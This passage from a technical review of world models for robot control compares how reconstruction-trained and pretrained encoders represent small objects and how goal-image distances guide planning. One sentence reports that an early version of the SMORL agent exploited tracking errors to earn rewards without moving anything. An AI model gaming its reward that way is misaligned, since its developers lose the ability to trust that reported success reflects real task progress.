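A perceptual loss, such as the LPIPS term in Dreamer 4, compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the original image and its reconstruction. It could help the autoencoder encode a small ball if the ball's outline changes those features strongly and a slight change in the lighting barely affects them. But a network trained to recognise the main subject of a photograph may also be insensitive to a 12-pixel ball, and an average over the whole image still gives large regions more weight.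 Settling this would require training the same autoencoder with each loss and comparing how accurately a probe can read the ball's position.

### Adding a prediction task

The last row of Lotter and colleagues' table suggests another kind of repair, which is to change what the network has to predict. This mattered more to the code than how the loss measured the error. Predicting the next frame gave a more informative code than reconstructing the last one, although both networks had the same architecture and minimized squared pixel error.

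*Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) keeps DreamerV3's pixel reconstruction and also trains the model to predict how the encoder's outputs, called embeddings, change over time. The paper reports significant improvements on Atari games and on control tasks with distracting backgrounds.

The extra term does not change the ball's share of the pixel loss, so its success is only indirect evidence that pixel counting was the problem. It may work because it favours things that persist from frame to frame, as Bredis and colleagues argue about their decoder-free agent. Its weakness is that if the embeddings omit the ball, a model can predict them perfectly without representing the ball.

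### A larger code or a sharper image

The simplest repair is to enlarge the code without changing the loss. Finn and colleagues' two ordinary autoencoders, with codes of 10 and 32 numbers, are a rough test of this. The autoencoder with the larger code reconstructed images better, but the robot missed by 24 cm when using it and by 8 cm when using the other. The two also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code size.

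Segmentation Dreamer shows that DreamerV3's usual latent code is large enough to represent the robot when the reconstruction target leaves out the background. The result doesn't rule out that a larger code could have held both the robot and the background video.

Higher resolution can increase the ball's error relative to the information penalty, but not relative to the lamp's error. Doubling the width and height of the image in the example multiplies both errors by four, to 12 units for the ball and 41 for the lamp, so the lamp still adds 3.4 times as much. If the loss sums over pixels, both errors grow relative to the information penalty. The ball's position now takes 14 bits instead of 12, and the nonlinear VAE keeps the ball up to a decoder noise of 0.79, compared with 0.42 before. Doubling the resolution therefore offsets the penalty about as well as giving the ball's pixels a weight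 of 3.4. If the loss averages over pixels, this advantage disappears.

An experiment with two code sizes, two loss weights on the ball's pixels, and a nonlinear probe for the ball's position would help to show why the ball is missing. If the code is too small, either a larger code or a higher weight should restore the ball. If the training signal is too weak, the higher weight should restore it, but a larger code should make little difference.

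### Who decides what matters

The masked targets provide the clearest support for the explanation, because Kim and colleagues changed little else. But their cleanest comparisons involve robot bodies. For balls, bullets and buttons, the evidence is Kaiser and colleagues' conjecture about Pong, Olson and colleagues' report on Space Invaders, and a larger lead on some Meta-World tasks.

Most of the repairs also depend on someone's judgement. A person chose which objects to mask or mark, or supplied a picture of the finished task. Geng and colleagues' control term relies on a controller that has already learned the task, and TaskSense assumes that whatever reveals the robot's actions is important. Kim and colleagues considered Atari games beyond the scope of their method because it may be hard to express what matters in them as a mask. OC-STORM later showed that a few marked frames per game can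 be enough, but someone still has to know which objects to mark.

If a task-specific mask leaves out something the task needs, it can cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The cheetah's mask left out the ground, so the loss didn't penalize the encoder for discarding it. Clipping avoids this risk because it treats all objects alike, but it can't prioritize a ball over a moving background that the model still predicts badly. An encoder that must be trained before the task is chosen can't use a task-specific mask.

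## Goals specified by reconstruction-trained codes

One reason to train an encoder before choosing the task is that people can then set tasks with images. Someone shows the robot an image of the desired outcome, such as the ball in the cup, and the image replaces a reward.

The encoder turns the goal image into a goal embedding, z_g, and the current camera image into a code, z. The agent then tries to make the two codes match. In reinforcement learning, it receives the reward

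r = −‖z − z_g‖

at each step, where the bars stand for the straight-line distance between the codes. An agent with a world model can plan instead. It draws many random sequences of actions, predicts the code ẑ at the end of each, and keeps the sequences with the smallest squared distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖². It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, a search called the cross-entropy method. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that such a planner ranks its candidates by latent distance alone.

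Measuring a robot's progress by the distance between the codes of the current image and the goal image can go wrong in three ways. The code may omit the ball, so that "ball in cup" and "ball on floor" are the same goal. It may include the ball but give it so little weight that other differences between the images determine what the robot does. Or it may give the ball enough weight, but the distance may not shrink as the robot makes progress. To fetch the ball, for example, the robot may first have to move its arm away from its position in the goal image. A better way of comparing codes could fix the last two problems, but an omitted ball requires a different code.

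### Distances in the ball example

If a code preserves pixel distance, the codes of two images are exactly as far apart as the images themselves. Moving the 12-pixel ball, which has a contrast of 0.5, clear of its old position then adds 6.0 to the squared distance, the same amount that drawing it in the wrong place adds to the pixel loss. A uniform brightness shift of 0.05 adds 10.24. If the goal image shows the ball in the cup, an image with the ball on the floor is therefore closer to it than an image with the ball in the cup and slightly brighter light.

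A difference in lighting that the robot can't affect adds 10.24 to the squared distance of every candidate plan, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does weaken a reward based on unsquared distance. Putting the ball in the cup raises that reward by √6.0 ≈ 2.45 if the lighting matches the goal image, but only by √16.24 − √10.24 ≈ 0.83 if it doesn't.

The robot's arm competes more directly with the ball for influence on the reward, because the robot controls the arm. Suppose the arm covers 300 pixels at the same contrast. If the robot puts the ball in the cup but finishes with its arm clear of the pose in the goal image, the squared distance is 150, which is 25 times the 6.0 it would get by matching the arm's pose and leaving the ball on the floor. A robot that can't yet do both gets a better reward by matching the pose and ignoring the ball.

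Pixel distance also gives the robot little guidance. If the ball is a 4 by 4 square without its corners, the squared distance is 2.0 when the ball is one pixel to the side of its target, 4.0 at two pixels, 5.0 at three and 6.0 at four. It stays at 6.0 when the ball is farther away, so it doesn't show whether the robot is pushing the ball in the right direction.

### How a VAE changes the weights

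In a linear VAE with β = 1, the weights follow from Tipping and Bishop's solution. Let v be the variance of the images along one direction and s = σ² the variance of the decoder noise. The VAE uses the direction only if v is greater than s. If an image lies at distance y from the average image along this direction, its mean code is

μ = y · √(v − s) / v

Since y has variance v, the mean code has variance (v − s)/v. This is close to 1 for any direction well above the threshold, whether its variance is ten times the noise or a thousand times, so features well above the threshold contribute about equally per direction to the variance of the mean code. Features below the threshold contribute nothing, because the mean code doesn't vary in their directions.

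At σ = 0.1, the brightness direction has a code variance of 0.999 and all the ball's directions have zero, so the goal embedding contains no information about the ball. At σ = 0.05, the ball's strongest waves have a code variance of 0.72, although their pixel variance is more than 1,100 times smaller than the brightness direction's.

The ball can even contribute more than the lamp to the distance between codes. Suppose the VAE has 32 latent dimensions at σ = 0.05 and uses one for brightness and 31 for the ball. For two random images, brightness then adds an average of 2.0 to the squared distance between the codes, and the ball adds about 43. In squared pixel distance, brightness adds 20.5 and the ball adds 6.0. The 31 waves are also broad, so the code distance keeps growing until the ball is more than ten pixels from its target, which guides the robot from further away.

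A feature's weight in this code depends on how many latent directions encode it, not on how many pixels it covers. A good nonlinear VAE might describe the ball by two coordinates and a two-jointed arm by two angles, and would then weight the ball and arm about equally. An ordinary autoencoder has no tendency to weight features this way, because its loss doesn't set the scale of its latent values.

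### Imagined goals

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) used a VAE in this way to train robot arms. In its method, RIG, the robot practises without human help by drawing random latent codes to use as goals. At test time, a person supplies a goal image. The decoder's loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error, but it also sums errors over all pixels regardless of the task.

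In a test where a real robot had to push a puck across a table, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, while an agent that used squared pixel error as its reward missed by 14.9 cm. In simulated pushing, changing only the reward from pixel error to latent distance also made learning faster. RIG did much better than an agent that measured distance in the code of an ordinary autoencoder, as one would expect if the KL term makes latent distances more meaningful.

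Nair and colleagues also tried dividing the squared difference in each latent dimension by the encoder's noise variance in that dimension. This worked much worse than plain distance. They suspect that very small noise variances made the rewards extremely large. The linear formula suggests another reason. The noise variance in a linear VAE is s/v, so the division changes a direction's weight from (v − s)/v to (v − s)/s, which again grows with the variance in pixels. At σ = 0.05, the brightness direction would have a weight of 4,095, and each of the ball's strongest waves would have a weight of 2.5.

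RIG is good evidence that a reconstruction-trained code can specify where a small object should go. Its scenes were favourable because little varied except the arm and the objects it had to move. The comparisons didn't include an encoder trained without reconstruction, so they can't show whether one would have done better.

### When the robot outweighs the object

Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG, gives rare images more weight when it trains its VAE. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) tested it on pushing tasks with hurdles on the table. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit's agent always matched the arm's position and not the puck's, as the sums for the 300-pixel arm predict.

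ROLL cuts the background and the robot out of the image and encodes what is left with a second VAE. The agent's reward depends only on the distance between these object codes. With ROLL, the object ended up closer to its target than with Skew-Fit in four of five simulated tasks, and about equally close in the fifth, opening a door. A door covers far more of the image than a puck, which may be why ROLL didn't improve on Skew-Fit there. In all five tasks, the distance between object codes followed the object's true distance from the target much more closely than the distance between whole-scene codes did.

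ROLL's object VAE also learns by reconstructing pixels, so a pixel loss can produce a good goal code once the arm and background are removed. But the two VAEs were trained on different images. The object VAE was trained on images of the object in random positions, while the scene VAE was first trained on images of the arm moving at random, in which a puck may seldom move. A puck that rarely moves adds little variance to the images and could fall below the VAE's threshold.

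The scene code probably did contain the puck's position, however. ROLL's agent still gets the current state of the table from the scene VAE, and it pushed the puck accurately. (The puck always starts in the same place, so the arm's position may also reveal something about where the puck is.) Skew-Fit therefore seems more likely to have failed because the puck's position was underweighted than because it was missing from the code.

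An object can also be missing from the goal because the arm hides it in the picture. When Wang and colleagues removed 85% of the puck's pixels from single frames, the position estimated by the object VAE alone was off by 3.1 cm on average. A memory network trained to handle hidden objects reduced the error to about 1 cm by using earlier frames. The agent has earlier frames of its current scene, but a goal given as a single photograph has none.

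*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of measuring distance to a goal in a Dreamer-style model that learned without rewards. The agent, LEXA, explores by itself before receiving goal images. One version uses cosine distance, rewarding the agent when the angle between the latent codes of the current and goal images is small. The other uses temporal distance, a network's estimate of how many time steps it would take to get from the current image to the goal image. The table shows the percentage of goals reached, averaged over three training runs.

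| Goals | Cosine distance | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: move a kettle, switch, cabinet door and so on | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Bins: reach, or move one or two blocks | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Four-legged robot: take up a pose | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Two-legged robot: take up a pose | 73.1 | 36.7 |

Mendonca and colleagues explain that cosine distance compares the whole image, and the robot's own position is the easiest part of it to match. The agent therefore matches its pose and ignores the objects. A robot can change its pose in a few steps, so temporal distance gives less weight to pose and more to objects. The results fit this explanation well. Cosine distance did better where only the pose mattered, and temporal distance did better where the robot had to move objects. Temporal distance's lead was larger in the kitchen than with the bins, and the kitchen has more objects, which are harder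 to see.

The temporal version succeeded with the same kind of reconstruction-trained model, so those codes can hold much of the information about the objects. The temporal version is an imperfect test of weighting, because it compares the encoder's direct outputs, while the cosine version compares the more compressed latent states, which may have lost some detail.

Two LEXA results are also counterexamples to the idea that reconstruction loses small objects. In a single training run, LEXA reached 84% of the goals in a ball-in-cup task, which would be hard without information about the ball. In a separate pushing test, its temporal version left a puck 2.3 cm from its target, compared with 4.9 cm for Skew-Fit and 7.7 cm for RIG. All three methods learned their codes by reconstruction.

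A goal image can remove the need to encode a small object. LEXA scored 937 out of 1,000 on Reacher-hard, a task with a tiny target, where the first Dreamer scored 8. The goal image shows the arm in the right pose, so the agent can succeed by copying the pose, whether or not its code contains the target.

### Encoding what the goal changes

Another approach is to give the encoder the goal image during training. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) trains a world model, GAP, whose encoder receives the current image x and the goal image x_g together. The decoder reconstructs the difference x_g − x instead of the image itself. Training uses recordings of random movements and treats the last frame of each as the goal.

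Anything that looks the same in both images disappears from this target, so objects that differ between recordings but stay still within each one need no latent capacity. The ball remains if the robot has to move it, and leaving it out still adds 6.0 units of error. The arm and the lamp also remain if they differ from the goal image. For this reason, Nair and colleagues expect GAP to have trouble with changing light and moving distractions.

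They chose this target because a planner needs accurate predictions for some action sequences more than others. Suppose the best sequence has true cost c₁ and another has cost cᵢ. The planner is certain to choose a sequence within ε of the best if the model's error is below ε for the best sequence and below cᵢ − c₁ − ε for every sequence outside that margin. With a best cost of 2 and ε = 1, the model can be wrong by almost 7 about a sequence with cost 10, but only by almost 1 about one with cost 4. Accuracy therefore matters most near the goal, where the difference image is also simplest to predict.

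GAP did shift its errors in this way. Over 1,000 random action sequences in a block-pushing task, it had the highest average error of the models compared, but by far the lowest on the ten sequences that came closest to the goal. In 200 trials per task, it succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than the other methods on three of four tasks with blocks and doors.

On video of a real robot, a standard prediction model failed to model a small spoon that the arm was moving, while the GAP version captured its motion. However, a version that received the goal image but still predicted whole frames had an equally low error on this kind of video. Receiving the goal image therefore seems to have mattered more there than changing what the decoder predicted.

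*Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) gives each object its own code, with separate parts for appearance and position. Its agent, SMORL, splits a goal image into objects and works on one at a time. The agent finds the matching object in the current image by appearance, and its reward is the negative distance between the two position codes, so the size of the other objects does not affect the reward.

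When rearranging pucks from random starting positions, SMORL left them closer to their targets than RIG and Skew-Fit did. On a simpler pushing task, it did about as well as the better of the two. An agent given the true coordinates did much better than SMORL, perhaps because SMORL's encoder sometimes missed objects or lost them behind the arm. An early version relied on the encoder to track objects from frame to frame, and the agent learned to exploit tracking errors to earn rewards without moving anything.

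SMORL's encoder also learns by reconstructing images. Like ROLL, it changes how the code divides the scene and keeps the pixel loss.

### Planning with frozen encoders

Many recent planners use an encoder already trained on large collections of photographs. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, which learns without reconstructing pixels. DINOv2 divides an image into 14 by 14 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A second network predicts how these codes change with the robot's actions, and the planner chooses actions that minimize the squared distance between the predicted codes and those of a goal image.

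They compared this with world models that learned their own encoders from the same recordings, without rewards. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 pairs of starting and goal images.

| World model | Maze | Two rooms and a door | Arm pose | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| IRIS, which uses a discrete autoencoder | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 |
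| TD-MPC2, which has no decoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DINOv2, one code for the whole image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| DINOv2, one code for each patch | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |

DreamerV3 did as well as DINO-WM on the two navigation tasks, so a reconstruction-trained code was good enough there. DreamerV3 did much worse than DINO-WM on the block task, where the block has to reach the right position and angle. TD-MPC2 failed on every task because it normally depends on rewards to shape its codes.

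DINO-WM's lead over DreamerV3 on the block comes more from using patches than from the lack of a pixel loss. With a single DINOv2 code for the whole image, the success rate was 44%, 14 points above DreamerV3's. Using all the patch codes added another 46 points. The same encoder with patches succeeded only 8% of the time when there were 200 recordings instead of 18,500, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the codes lack information about the block.

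Zhou and colleagues also added a pixel loss when training the network that predicts future codes. The success rate with the block fell from 92% to 80%. If each figure comes from 50 trials, the difference is only 1.8 times its standard error. The encoder stayed frozen, so this test does not measure how a pixel loss affects an encoder.

The comparison also doesn't show why DreamerV3 did badly with the block. Its code may have omitted the block's angle or included it with too little weight. The best evidence for an omission is that Zhang and colleagues' probes of DreamerV3 in other scenes recovered a small object's position but often not its shape. If the code omits shape, a goal image of a small square would have almost the same embedding as one of a small circle. The code may also omit a block's angle, since turning the block slightly changes few pixels.

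*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders more fairly by keeping DINO-WM's predictor and planner and changing only the frozen encoder. The encoders included a masked autoencoder and SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The last column shows how far loose particles ended up from the desired shape, so lower is better there.

| Frozen encoder | Maze, % | Two rooms, % | T-shaped block, % | Particles, error |
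|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, base size | 88 | 56 | 72 | 0.30 |
| SigLIP, base size | 100 | 86 | 68 | 0.42 |
| DINOv2, base size | 72 | 82 | 88 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2, small | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |

The masked autoencoder was clearly worse than DINOv2 in the two rooms and with the block, but it was the best of these four encoders with the particles. It also did slightly better than SigLIP with the block. Small gaps are weak evidence here, since the two sizes of DINOv2 differ by 28 points in the maze. A masked autoencoder may also hold the right information in a form that plain distance doesn't capture well, as its weak linear-probe results suggest.

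The masked autoencoder's 72% is far above the 30% that DreamerV3 reached on the same task in Zhou and colleagues' test. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that training by pixel reconstruction doesn't in itself prevent a code from serving as a goal. The masked autoencoder has a separate code for each patch and was trained on many photographs, and either could account for the difference.

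Patch codes can reintroduce weighting by area even without a pixel loss. If a ball fits inside one patch, moving it elsewhere mainly changes 2 of the 196 patch codes. Moving an arm that covers 20 patches may change 40. A squared distance summed over all patches then gives the arm about 20 times the weight of the ball, unless moving the ball changes its patch codes unusually strongly or also changes the codes of neighbouring patches. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds another encoder to DINOv2 and two similar networks to suppress task-irrelevant information, which suggests that irrelevant detail is a problem for these features too.

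### Distances that don't track progress

Even a perfect code doesn't guarantee a useful measure of distance to the goal. Zadaianchuk and colleagues gave a standard agent the exact coordinates of all the objects and rewarded it for bringing them all to their targets at once. The agent could rearrange two objects, but when there were three or four it couldn't rearrange any. SMORL, given the same coordinates, could still rearrange three or four by working on one object at a time. Some of SMORL's advantage may therefore come from dividing up the goal rather than from a better code.

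In a task with two pucks, RIG even outperformed an agent that had the true positions. Nair and colleagues think the reward based on true positions had local minima, states in which any small movement increases the total distance to the goal even though the robot hasn't reached it.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) isolates this problem most clearly. It replaced the learned world model with the real simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored each plan by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away, but in 41% when it was twenty steps away. The scoring did not use an encoder, so the drop cannot be explained by an encoder omitting an object or weighting it poorly.

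Reaching a goal sometimes requires a detour. The gripper may have to move away from its final position before it can grasp an object, and a planner with a five-step horizon scores that move as a loss. Intermediate goals within the planner's range help, and so can a score that measures progress instead of closeness, such as LEXA's temporal distance.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) describes another study that changed the score but kept the encoder fixed. Latent distance ranked the candidate plans wrongly, but a learned estimate of how easily the robot could reach the goal ranked them correctly. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also uses learned costs. Its world model predicts frozen codes from I-JEPA, an encoder trained to predict codes instead of pixels. The codes cover 256 patches, with 1,280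 numbers for each patch.

A learned cost can give more weight to weakly encoded information about the ball, but it can't distinguish two goals that have exactly the same code. If a new cost makes an agent succeed with the same encoder, the code must already have contained information about the ball. If the agent still fails, a nonlinear probe for the ball's position can help show whether the problem is in the encoder or the new cost.
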